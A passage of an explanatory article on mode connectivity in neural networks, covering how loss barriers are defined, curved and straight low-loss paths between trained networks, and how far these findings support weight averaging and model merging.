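# Mode connectivity in neural networks and its use to justify weight averaging

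## Networks as points in weight space, and how a loss barrier is measured

Two neural networks of the same design, trained separately on the same task, end up with different weights. Yet a continuous path between those weights often exists along which performance stays close to that of the two networks, a property called mode connectivity. Linear mode connectivity is the stronger property that the straight line between the weights is such a path. Researchers described the general, curved form in 2018, mainly in image classifiers. The straight-line form has since become the usual reason given for weight averaging, a popular practice that takes little compute and builds one model by averaging the weights of several.

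Model merging, which includes weight averaging, combines the weights of several models without training them jointly. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) estimates that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model repository Hugging Face, came from a merge. The argument for averaging is that if every point on the line between two models works, the midpoint works too. How far this argument holds depends on what "works" means, which researchers have measured in different ways.

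### How a network gets its weights

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The adjustable numbers in that chain are the network's weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this literature, has about 274,000 weights, and Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion.

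The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples; lower is better. Classifiers and language models mostly use cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. If a language model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. At a probability of one tenth, the loss is 2.30 nats.

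Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to lower the loss. It starts from random weights. At each step, it draws a small batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training takes thousands of steps or far more.

Randomness in training comes from the starting weights and from the data, through the order of the examples and any random alterations to them. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so two runs with different seeds finish at different weights even when everything else is the same. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses "SGD noise" only for the randomness in the data, so two runs can share their starting weights and still differ in SGD noise.

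Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on narrower material, and the amount of training varies widely. It includes post-training (instruction tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning), which turns a base model into an assistant, and continued pretraining, which is a further long run on text from one domain. According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), the code model Qwen2.5-Coder went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. A model tuned for one domain by either method is called a specialist.

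LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It leaves the base weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, replacing W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so 8,192 numbers are enough to correct a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million weights. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a rank-1 LoRA on six layers of Llama-3.1-8B learned to break lines of text at a given width in 400 steps of four documents each. Adding BA to W gives an ordinary set of weights, so LoRA models can be averaged like any others.

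### Weight space and the line between two networks

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, form a single vector, θ. In *Visualizing Mode Connectivity*, Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson treat θ as a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. Every point in this space is a complete network, though most of these networks are useless. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, with the loss at each point as its height. A mode is a point with low loss that training has reached.

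Pictures of a loss landscape in 274,000 dimensions can only show flat slices of it. Izmailov and colleagues take three points, such as three trained networks, and compute the loss at each node of a grid on the plane through them. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 requires testing a million networks, and their most detailed still images took about two days on three graphics processors. Two valleys that look separate in one slice may be connected outside it.

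For two networks A and B of the same design, each weight in A has a counterpart in B, and the straight line between them is

θ(α) = (1−α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

The interpolated network is A at α = 0 and B at α = 1. At α = 1/2 it is the average of the two, so each weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in A and B. Some papers multiply A's weights by α instead, which only swaps the endpoints.

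The loss can rise on the straight line between two networks that are both perfect. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is 4x. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both perfect, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), outputs 6.25x. At x = 1, the average has a squared error of about 5.06, while the two original settings have none. Every setting with w₁w₂ = 4 is also perfect, and these settings form a curve that joins the original two through (2, 2), much like the curved paths that exist between real networks. On the straight line between two independently trained classifiers, Izmailov and colleagues found that the loss rose to the level of untrained networks.

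### Averaging weights is not averaging outputs

An older way to combine networks is the ensemble, which runs all of them on the same input and averages their outputs. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, set the two operations side by side for classifiers. Their "LogitMix" averages the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class, of two separate networks. Their "WeightMix" averages the weights first and then runs the one network that results. Writing f(θ; x) for the output of network θ on input x, the ensemble computes

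(1−α) f(θ_A; x) + α f(θ_B; x),

and the weight average computes f((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B; x). The two would agree if outputs were a linear function of the weights, which in a network with more than one layer they are not. In the two-weight example the ensemble gives exactly 4x.

An ensemble of five models stores all five and runs each of them on every input, while an average of their weights needs only the memory and computation of one model. However, cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of an ensemble that averages logits is never higher than the correspondingly weighted average of its members' losses. No such bound holds for averaged weights, because averaging produces a new network, at a point in weight space that training may never have visited. The argument for why this network might outperform the ones it was averaged from is separate and concerns the shape of the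 region around them.

Fine-tuned models allow a second description of the same arithmetic. Crisostomi defines the task vector of a fine-tuned model as its weights minus those of the pretrained model it started from, τ = θ_tuned − θ_pre. The plain average of two models tuned from the same base is then

θ_pre + ½τ_A + ½τ_B,

that is, the base model with half of each model's change applied. Moving along the line from a base model to its tuned version amounts to adding a growing fraction of one task vector. The operation also runs backwards: as Crisostomi recounts, subtracting the task vector of a model tuned on toxic text makes the base model less toxic.

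### Two definitions of the loss barrier

A loss barrier is the largest rise of the loss along the straight line, above some baseline. The baseline is where definitions part. Frankle and colleagues use the mean of the two endpoints:

B_mean = max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)].

They state it for error, the share of wrong answers, and evaluate 30 evenly spaced points on the line. Since training runs are noisy, they accept a pair as linearly connected when the barrier is below 2%. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, compare each point with the chord, the straight line that joins the two endpoint losses:

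B_chord = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1−α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }.

When both endpoints have the same loss, the chord between them is flat and the definitions give the same barrier. For example, if both endpoint losses are 0.2 and the loss peaks at 0.9 at the midpoint, the baseline is 0.2 under either definition and the barrier is 0.7.

If the endpoints have losses of 0.2 and 2.0 and the loss rises linearly between them, the highest loss on the line is 2.0 and the mean of the endpoints is 1.1, so B_mean is 0.9. B_chord is 0 because the loss never leaves the chord. Entezari and colleagues say they changed the baseline so that a linear change in loss would not count as a barrier. The two barriers can differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, because the chord is never further than that from their mean. Here the gap is 1.8 and the barriers differ by 0.9, the maximum.

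Papers on language models use two more baselines. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which invokes linear mode connectivity to justify blending a quick-answering model with a slower reasoning one, counts only a rise above the worse endpoint as a barrier. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) measures how far the loss on the line from a tuned model to its base rises above the tuned model's loss.

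| Baseline | Endpoints 0.2 and 0.2, midpoint 0.9 | Endpoints 0.2 and 2.0, even rise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the endpoints (Frankle and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chord (Entezari and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Worse endpoint (*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Tuned model's own loss (Wang) | 0.7 | 1.8 if the tuned model is the better end, 0 if it is the worse |

The choice of baseline often hardly matters. In four model families that Wang tested, the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the post-trained model to its base, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. Wang's baseline gives no barrier, and the mean of the endpoint losses would give one of only 0.02 to 0.045 nats.

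The choice matters a lot for specialist models because their endpoint losses usually differ. A mathematics model and a code model, both tested on mathematics, resemble the example with losses of 0.2 and 2.0. A B_mean of 0.9 would only reflect that one of the models is bad at mathematics. A B_chord of 0 wouldn't mean the merge is good, since the average of the two models has a loss of 1.1, far worse than the mathematics model's 0.2. A barrier is therefore hard to interpret without both endpoint losses.

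The measured barrier also depends on how many points on the line researchers evaluate. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, evaluate 51, while *Task Vector Descent* evaluates six between the Qwen2.5 base models and their Coder versions, including the endpoints. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier at the midpoint differed from the maximum over the line by less than 0.0001, so they reported only the midpoint. This saves a lot of computing, but they observed it only in their classifiers, and the midpoint would understate the barrier if the peak were off-center. A barrier also gives no information about the best point on the line. Kiss and colleagues mixed pairs of wide ResNet-20 classifiers in a ratio of nine to one, after reordering the units of one network to match the other, and gained 0.18 percentage points of test accuracy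 on average over the nearer parent.

### Loss or accuracy, and on which data

A barrier measured in cross-entropy has no upper limit, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) therefore uses an accuracy barrier, which stays between 0 and 1. In their version, Kiss and colleagues compare the average accuracy of the endpoints with the lowest accuracy on the line between them.

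The line between two networks can have a barrier in loss but not in accuracy. If a two-class classifier's confidence in the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.55 along the line, its loss rises from 0.01 to 0.60 but its accuracy does not change. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) points out that the accuracy barrier is an absolute difference, so it does not account for how hard the task is. A fall from 98% to 88% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both barriers of ten points, though the second halves the number of correct answers.

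For language models, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports perplexity alongside the loss barrier. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a barrier of 0.7 nats means that perplexity roughly doubles. *Task Vector Descent* scores each point by whether the code generated by the model at that point passes tests on 500 programming problems.

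The size of a barrier depends on the examples used to compute the loss as well as on the score. Entezari and colleagues report lower barriers on test data than on training data, partly because the networks make more errors on test data before averaging, which leaves less room for the error to rise. Their ResNet-18 networks, trained on the hundred-class image set CIFAR-100, had a training barrier of 0.99, so the averaged network was guessing at random. On test images the same networks got 43% wrong before averaging, so a fall to random guessing could add at most about 56 points.

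Two networks can also be linearly connected on test data but not on training data. Frankle and colleagues made pairs of Inception-v3 image classifiers by copying a network partway through training and finishing the copies with different SGD noise. Pairs that split at epoch 28 or later were linearly connected on test images, but no split point they tried was late enough to connect them on training images. Lin and Wang found a similar mismatch in small networks that memorise their training examples long before they can handle new ones. In one of their settings, the barrier in test loss stayed near zero for most pairs, while the barrier in training loss closed only for pairs that split late.

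Measuring a barrier between fine-tuned language models also requires choosing a data set, because the parents don't share one. Wang computes the loss on 24 passages of Wikipedia text, about 12,000 tokens, even for models tuned on code or mathematics. A flat loss between the parents on that text is evidence that the blended models still handle ordinary prose, but only a test on code will show whether they can still program.

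## Curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks

In 2018, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found curved paths between separately trained classifiers on which the loss hardly rises. Until then, the steep rise in loss on the straight line between two such networks had long supported the view that each sits in its own minimum, surrounded by regions of high loss.

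Garipov and colleagues trained two networks of each design from different random starting weights. Most were image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. In VGG-16, an older design, each layer feeds only the next, while ResNets and wide ResNets also pass each block's input around the block. For each pair, they evaluated 121 points on the straight line between the two networks and on a trained curve. The table gives the worst value on each path. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights.

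| Network and data | Training loss: endpoints | Worst on line | Worst on curve | Test error: endpoints | Worst on line | Worst on curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.6–5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 4.5–4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 29–30% | 99% | 31% |
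| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.10 | 24% | 99% | 26% |

A classifier that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.30 on ten classes and 4.61 on a hundred, so the worst points on the straight lines are about as bad as untrained networks. On the curves, the test error stays within two percentage points of the endpoints. The same method worked on a small recurrent network that predicts the next word. Its test perplexity was 79 at the endpoints, rose to 616 on the straight line and stayed at or below 84 on the curve.

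The straight line fails because averaging combines parts that training fitted to different partners. In the two-weight example, the factor of 6.25 for the average of (1, 4) and (4, 1) breaks down into four products:

¼(1·4 + 4·1 + 1·1 + 4·4) = 6.25.

The products 1·4 and 4·1 are the correct outputs of the original networks. The products 1·1 and 4·4 pair one network's first weight with the other's second weight, and they push the result away from 4.

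### Training a curve between two fixed networks

Garipov's method leaves the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, untouched and trains only the path between them. One form of the path is a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

The curve starts at w₁, ends at w₂ and bends toward θ without reaching it. Since θ is itself a full set of weights, the method has as many numbers to train as the network has. The aim is to make the average loss over the curve as small as possible:

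ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt.

Training starts with θ halfway between w₁ and w₂, so the curve is initially a straight line. At each step, the method draws a random t between 0 and 1, computes the weights φ(t), and runs that network on a batch of training examples. Backpropagation gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights at φ(t). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is 2t(1−t)g, so the method moves θ a little in the opposite direction. The factor 2t(1−t) is one half in the middle of the curve and zero at the ends, which don't depend on θ.

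A chain of two straight segments works the same way. The path runs straight from w₁ to θ for t up to 0.5, then straight from θ to w₂, so θ lies on the path, at the bend.

An epoch (one pass through the training data) of curve training usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of normal training. Batch normalization layers rescale activations with averages collected during training. If a network has these layers, testing a point on the curve takes an extra pass over the data, because training did not collect averages for the weights at that point.

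In the two-weight example, θ = (1.5, 1.5) gives a curve through (2, 2). The product of the two weights stays between 3.94 and 4 along the whole curve, so the squared error at x = 1 never exceeds 0.004, compared with 5.06 at the midpoint of the straight line.

The method finds one of many possible paths. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, starting from the same bend but with different seeds. The bends ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, while the endpoints were 50 apart.

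A low training loss along the path doesn't guarantee a low test error. On the chain between two wide ResNets, the training loss never rose above 0.037, but the test error reached 10.4%, more than double the error at the endpoints.

A path could keep the loss low just by rescaling weights in ways that leave the outputs unchanged. To check for this, Garipov and colleagues built ensembles of the endpoint w₁ and a point φ(t) farther along the curve, using ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. From t = 0.4 onward, the ensemble's error was as low as that of an ensemble of the two endpoints. Averaging the outputs of two copies of the same function would not reduce the error, so the networks on the curve must compute different functions.

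### Pulling a chain of points down between two minima

Draxler and colleagues looked for the path between two trained networks with the lowest maximum loss. They adapted the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics for finding the easiest route between two stable states. It starts with points, called pivots, spaced evenly on the straight line between the two networks, and keeps the two ends fixed.

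If every pivot simply moved downhill, those near the top of a barrier would slide into the valleys on either side and leave the highest stretch of the path without any points. The method therefore removes the part of the gradient that runs along the path. If τ is the unit vector along the path at pivot p, the pivot moves in the direction

−(∇L(p) − (∇L(p)·τ)τ),

which is sideways only. After every step the method also spaces the pivots evenly again.

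The automated version, AutoNEB, adds pivots between rounds of this process. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 cycles of 1,000 or 2,000 steps. After each cycle, they evaluated the loss at nine points between neighboring pivots and added a new pivot wherever it rose well above a straight-line estimate. A run took about as much computing as training the network once.

AutoNEB can get stuck on a path with high loss. A detour through a third network may then help, because a path from A to B and a path from B to C together connect A to C, and the highest loss on the combined path is the higher of the two paths' maximum losses. The researchers trained ten networks of each architecture, replaced bad paths with better routes through other networks, and reported the highest loss on the routes that remained.

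For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest point of the paths. The test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, had even smaller increases. On CIFAR-10, the test error of the larger DenseNet rose from 4.9% to 5.1%.

CIFAR-100 was harder: the training loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298 along the path, and its test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. This is a real barrier, but it is small compared with an untrained network's loss of 4.6. Across the designs, deeper and wider networks tended to have lower peaks.

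### Why networks with spare units can be connected

The trend with width suggests that spare capacity helps. Draxler and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes exclusive or (XOR) with two hidden units. Swapping the two units gives an equally good network, but any path between the two arrangements misclassifies at least one input. A third unit makes the swap easy. It first becomes a copy of one of the original two. The copied unit then moves to its new role while its output weight is zero, and the other original unit changes places in the same way.

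Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, had already proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Any two settings of the weights with a loss of at most λ are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and ε, where ε depends on how smooth the data are and shrinks as the layer widens. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, note that the number of units must grow exponentially with the size of the input to keep this bound small. Their own theory covers networks with many layers and assumes a property that they could test in trained networks.

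A network is ε-dropout stable if, for each hidden layer, one can keep at most half of the units in that layer and in every hidden layer above it, multiply the outputs of the kept units by a constant, and set the rest to zero, with the loss rising by at most ε. Only one such choice of units has to exist, so removing a random half may raise the loss by more. The network also needn't have been trained with dropout (switching off random units).

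Under the theorem, any two ε-dropout-stable networks A and B are connected by a path of straight segments on which the loss is never more than ε above that of the worse network. The theorem applies to fully connected ReLU networks with a loss that is convex in the network's output, such as cross-entropy.

1. Shift A's outgoing weights gradually from all of its units to the half that works alone. Only the top layer changes, so the output along this segment is a weighted average of the outputs at its two ends. Convexity then keeps the loss at or below the higher of the two end values, which is at most ε above A's loss.
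2. Half of the units now have outgoing weights of zero and cannot affect the output. Give them the incoming weights of B's working half. The loss doesn't change.
3. Shift the outgoing weights from A's working half to B's. The output is again a weighted average, this time of two good networks.
4. A's old units are now idle, so use them as free space to move B's units into the positions that they have in B.
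5. Repeat the first step in reverse, to go from B's working half to the whole of B.

Each segment of the path changes either the top layer alone or weights that have no effect on the output. This avoids the mismatched weight products that raise the loss along the straight line between the networks. In deeper networks, emptying half of the units takes a series of such segments for each layer, so the number of segments grows in proportion to the depth.

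Noise stability is a stronger assumption, roughly that noise added to one layer barely disturbs the layers after it. Under this assumption, there is a path of only ten segments regardless of the network's depth, and the allowance ε falls as the inverse square root of the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested both assumptions on convolutional networks, treating each filter as a unit. Networks with 32 filters in each of three layers, trained on handwritten digits without dropout, were fairly dropout stable, judging by the best of 20 random selections of filters. The researchers also built one of their paths between two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout of whole filters. Training loss stayed fairly low on that path, but on the straight line between the networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. Networks trained without this kind of dropout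 met the noise conditions in all but the first few layers, so the theory fits ordinary training only approximately.

Spare units alone do not guarantee a low-loss path between solutions. The same paper proves that for any width there is a data set that two hidden units can fit perfectly, but for which no low-loss path connects some of the wider network's perfect solutions. Mode connectivity is therefore a property of the solutions that gradient training tends to find, and the theory explains it by their robustness.

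### Different training recipes and newer designs

The 2018 pairs differed only in their random seeds. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, applied Garipov's method to VGG-16 networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. They took one reference network and joined it to six others, each with a single change to the recipe:

- batches of 4,000 images instead of 100
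- the optimizer Adam instead of SGD
- a learning rate that fell steadily instead of in steps
- a weight penalty a hundred times smaller
- more widely spread starting weights
- no random cropping of the images.

A chain with one bend joined the reference network to each of the six other networks. Within a few epochs of curve training, every point on these chains was almost as accurate as the endpoints. Any two of the seven networks are therefore connected by a path through the reference network.

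These methods may be less dependable than the early results suggest. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues reran both in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025; ICML 2026). Four runs of AutoNEB on ResNet-20 gave peak training losses between 0.52 and 1.65, far above the 0.032 that Draxler's group reported. Part of the gap arises because the 2018 figure describes the paths left after a search through ten networks, while each rerun was a single attempt. A single run of AutoNEB is evidently unreliable, as Draxler and colleagues had also warned.

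Tian and colleagues raise a more serious objection to Garipov's results. They found that the published training script uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so running it twice gives two networks with identical starting weights. In VGG-16, the layers of two such networks had cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.98, compared with values near zero for independent networks. When they changed the seed and then trained a curve, the loss along it exceeded 1.15. They conclude that the 2018 results concerned networks that were already close together.

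The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Garipov's paper states that the paired networks had different random initializations and that the curve-finding experiments ran in TensorFlow, but the script that Tian's group inspected uses PyTorch. The script's default seed therefore doesn't show which networks the paper compared. The failed run is still direct evidence that the method can miss a path between independent networks.

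Tian and colleagues propose an algorithm that walks from one network to the other in thousands of small steps. Each step has four parts:

1. Move the weights of some layers slightly toward the destination.
2. Rescale each layer to restore the variance of its weights. Averaging two unrelated sets of weights shrinks their variance, by half at the midpoint, and this makes further training harder.
3. Train the network on a few batches until its loss falls below a threshold.
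4. Rescale again and save the result as the next point on the path.

The walk's success depends on which layers it moves. In ResNet-18, a walk that moved all layers together throughout hit a barrier and stalled. The algorithm therefore adds layers in stages, generally in the order data pass through the network. Without the training step, the loss rose above 4.

For each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, including a small image transformer, the researchers connected at least ten pairs of networks and kept the training loss below 0.1 along every path. Extra tuning brought the highest loss on the path between one ResNet-18 pair below 0.006. The algorithm also worked on newer compact classifiers such as MobileNet and EfficientNet. To check that the steps formed a continuous path, they evaluated 50 points on the straight lines between neighboring steps in several networks and found low loss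 there too.

Finding a path of low training loss between two ResNet-18 networks took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor and the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs of training, while training one of the networks took 30 epochs. The test loss rose along the path because the algorithm controls only the training loss.

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the layer-by-layer walk to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and to a small model that matches photographs with captions. They connected one pair of each kind of model, after replacing SGD with Adam in the training step. Neither is a language model, so the small recurrent network of 2018 remains the closest case among these experiments.

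### The average of two networks is not on the curve

Weight averaging uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks, ½(w₁ + w₂). On a Bézier curve, the coefficient of θ is 2t(1−t), which is zero only at the endpoints, so unless θ lies on the line through w₁ and w₂, the curve meets that line only at its endpoints. The curve's middle point, φ(½), is half as far from the average as θ is.

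The two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 have test errors of about 7%, and so does every point on the curve between them. Although the networks are mode connected, averaging their weights gives a network with a test error of 90%, the same as random guessing with ten classes. This average is the midpoint of the straight line between them.

One could instead use a network from the middle of the curve, but finding the curve requires the training data and many epochs of further training. Averaging is attractive because it needs neither. A curved low-loss path alone is therefore not a reason to expect a good average.

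Garipov and colleagues did find low-loss straight paths in a separate experiment, in which they kept training a single ResNet on CIFAR-100 and saved its weights every few epochs. Training loss and test error were both lower along the straight segments between consecutive saved networks than at the ends. Each pair of networks shared all but the last few epochs of training.

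## Straight low-loss paths and the role of a shared start

Garipov and colleagues found low loss along the straight lines between networks saved from a single run, which shared almost all of their training. The average of their two VGG-16 networks, which shared no training, did no better than random guessing. To find out how much shared training a straight low-loss path requires, researchers have split training runs into two branches at different points and compared the resulting networks.

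Linear mode connectivity requires low loss along the straight path between two networks. Every linearly connected pair is therefore also mode connected, but the VGG-16 pair shows that the reverse is false. Linear connectivity is also easier to rule out, because a high loss anywhere on the straight line disproves it. A failed search for a curved path is only weak evidence against mode connectivity, since another method might find one.

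*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with the term "linear mode connectivity". Nagarajan and Kolter had reported an example slightly earlier, in an appendix to *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained two fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting from the same random weights but giving each network its own random draw of training images. Every network on the straight line between the two trained networks had the same test error as those two. Nagarajan and Kolter concluded that, from a fixed start, SGD explores the same basin of the test loss whichever training set it receives.

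The two networks were not close together, and the distance between them grew with the size of the training set. *Stuck in a What?* (2016) had already reported that shuffling the order of the examples makes identical MNIST networks follow different paths. Training runs can therefore separate in weight space without a barrier forming between them, although on harder data a barrier usually forms.

### Splitting one training run in two

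Frankle and colleagues developed a test called instability analysis:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Finish training both copies, giving each its own data order and its own random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the finished copies.

If the barrier is below 2%, the network is stable at step k. The copies share the first k steps of training, so at k = 0 they share only their random starting weights.

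Identical starting weights (k = 0) were enough for stability in only one of the five networks tested, the small digit classifier LeNet, whose error rose by less than one percentage point along the line. For the other four, the error on the line reached the level of random guessing on both training and test images.

All of them became stable later, as this table shows. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

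| Network | Data | Stable on test images from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Two copies of ResNet-20 that share their first 2,000 training steps still have no barrier between them after another 61,000 steps on differently ordered data. The ImageNet networks need to share a larger fraction of their training. ResNet-50 becomes stable later when error is measured on training images.

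Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain why the barrier vanishes. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run from step k and restarted the learning-rate schedule (the planned sequence of step sizes). The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment. The barrier must therefore vanish because of the state that the network has reached by step k.

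How early a network becomes stable depends on which weights it has. In the same paper, the researchers removed the smallest weights of a trained network, reset the rest to their values at an early step and trained the sparse network again. Sparse ResNet-50 networks were stable from epoch 5, compared with epoch 18 for the full network, and sparse Inception-v3 networks from epoch 6, compared with epoch 28. At these high levels of sparsity, the networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. This result connects stability to the "lottery ticket hypothesis" in the paper's title, the conjecture that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can train alone to full accuracy.

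### Two fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model

Fine-tuning resembles instability analysis with a very late split, since every run starts from an already trained network, but in fine-tuning the task then changes. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested whether the runs still end up linearly connected.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on four sets of images. One was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The other three were the photographs ("real"), clip art ("clipart") and rough sketches ("quickdraw") from DomainNet, which sorts pictures by style. For comparison, they also trained networks from random weights on the same images.

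The study found no performance barrier between two fine-tuning runs on the same data, and some networks on the line between them performed slightly better than both ends. There were clear barriers between two networks trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same ones, which agrees with the results at k = 0. On CheXpert, there was even a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single run from random weights.

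The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. The table gives the distances in weight space.

| Target images | Between two fine-tuned networks | Between two networks trained from random weights | From a fine-tuned network to the pretrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |
| DomainNet clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| DomainNet real | 193 | 815 | 165 |

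These short distances may not explain the missing barrier. In the CheXpert row, the networks trained from random weights were only about a quarter further apart than the fine-tuned ones, yet they had a barrier between them.

The paper also gives "basin" a formal definition. Since curved low-loss paths seem to connect almost any two solutions, a loose definition would put all of them in one basin. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore require a basin to be a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Such a set S is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets three conditions:

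- The loss at a random point of S differs from the average loss over S by at most ε on average.
- Adding random noise of size about δ to points on the edge of S raises the expected loss to at least 2ε above that average.
- Continuing past the edge, along the line through two points of S, by a random distance of scale δ raises the expected loss by at least as much.

The first condition requires the loss to be nearly constant inside the basin, and the other two require it to be higher outside. With test error as the loss, each pair of fine-tuned DomainNet networks lay in a basin with ε between 0.003 and 0.006, or about half a percentage point. The average error inside the basin was 21% for the real and clipart domains and 33% for quickdraw. Pairs trained from random weights did not share a basin for any reasonable ε.

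Neyshabur and colleagues also suggest that pretraining enters its final basin before it ends, which would explain why fine-tuning from somewhat earlier checkpoints worked as well as from the last one. The evidence is indirect because it comes from accuracy after fine-tuning, not from barriers between the checkpoints.

### How the shared basin became a general claim

These findings are now the usual support for the broader claim that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint lie in the same basin and can therefore be averaged. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning typically changes the weights so little that the model stays in the basin of its pretrained parent. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) bases the claim on training history, stating that models that share an optimization trajectory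 can be interpolated with negligible loss of performance.

Both papers cite Frankle and colleagues, who trained copies of a network on the same images for the same task, varying only the SGD noise, and did not fine-tune from a pretrained model. The DomainNet and CheXpert experiments are closer to current practice, but their main comparisons are between two runs on the same target data. Developers often want to merge a mathematics specialist with a code specialist, which share a base model but differ in training data, and often in the length and method of training. Image classifiers that differ only in data order are weak evidence about merging such models.

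*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) explicitly assumes a "merge-ready initialization", a starting model chosen so that all the versions tuned from it separately stay within one connected region of low loss. The assumption is legitimate in a theorem, but anyone who applies the theorem has to check that their own checkpoint satisfies it.

Some descriptions of linear mode connectivity leave out the shared start. *Extra-Merge* (2026), for example, says it establishes that models trained independently on the same task can often be connected by a straight low-loss path. The paper cites Frankle and colleagues among others, but their results are evidence against this claim. In four of their five networks, error on the straight path rose to the level of random guessing even when the models had started from identical weights.

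### How much a shared start guarantees

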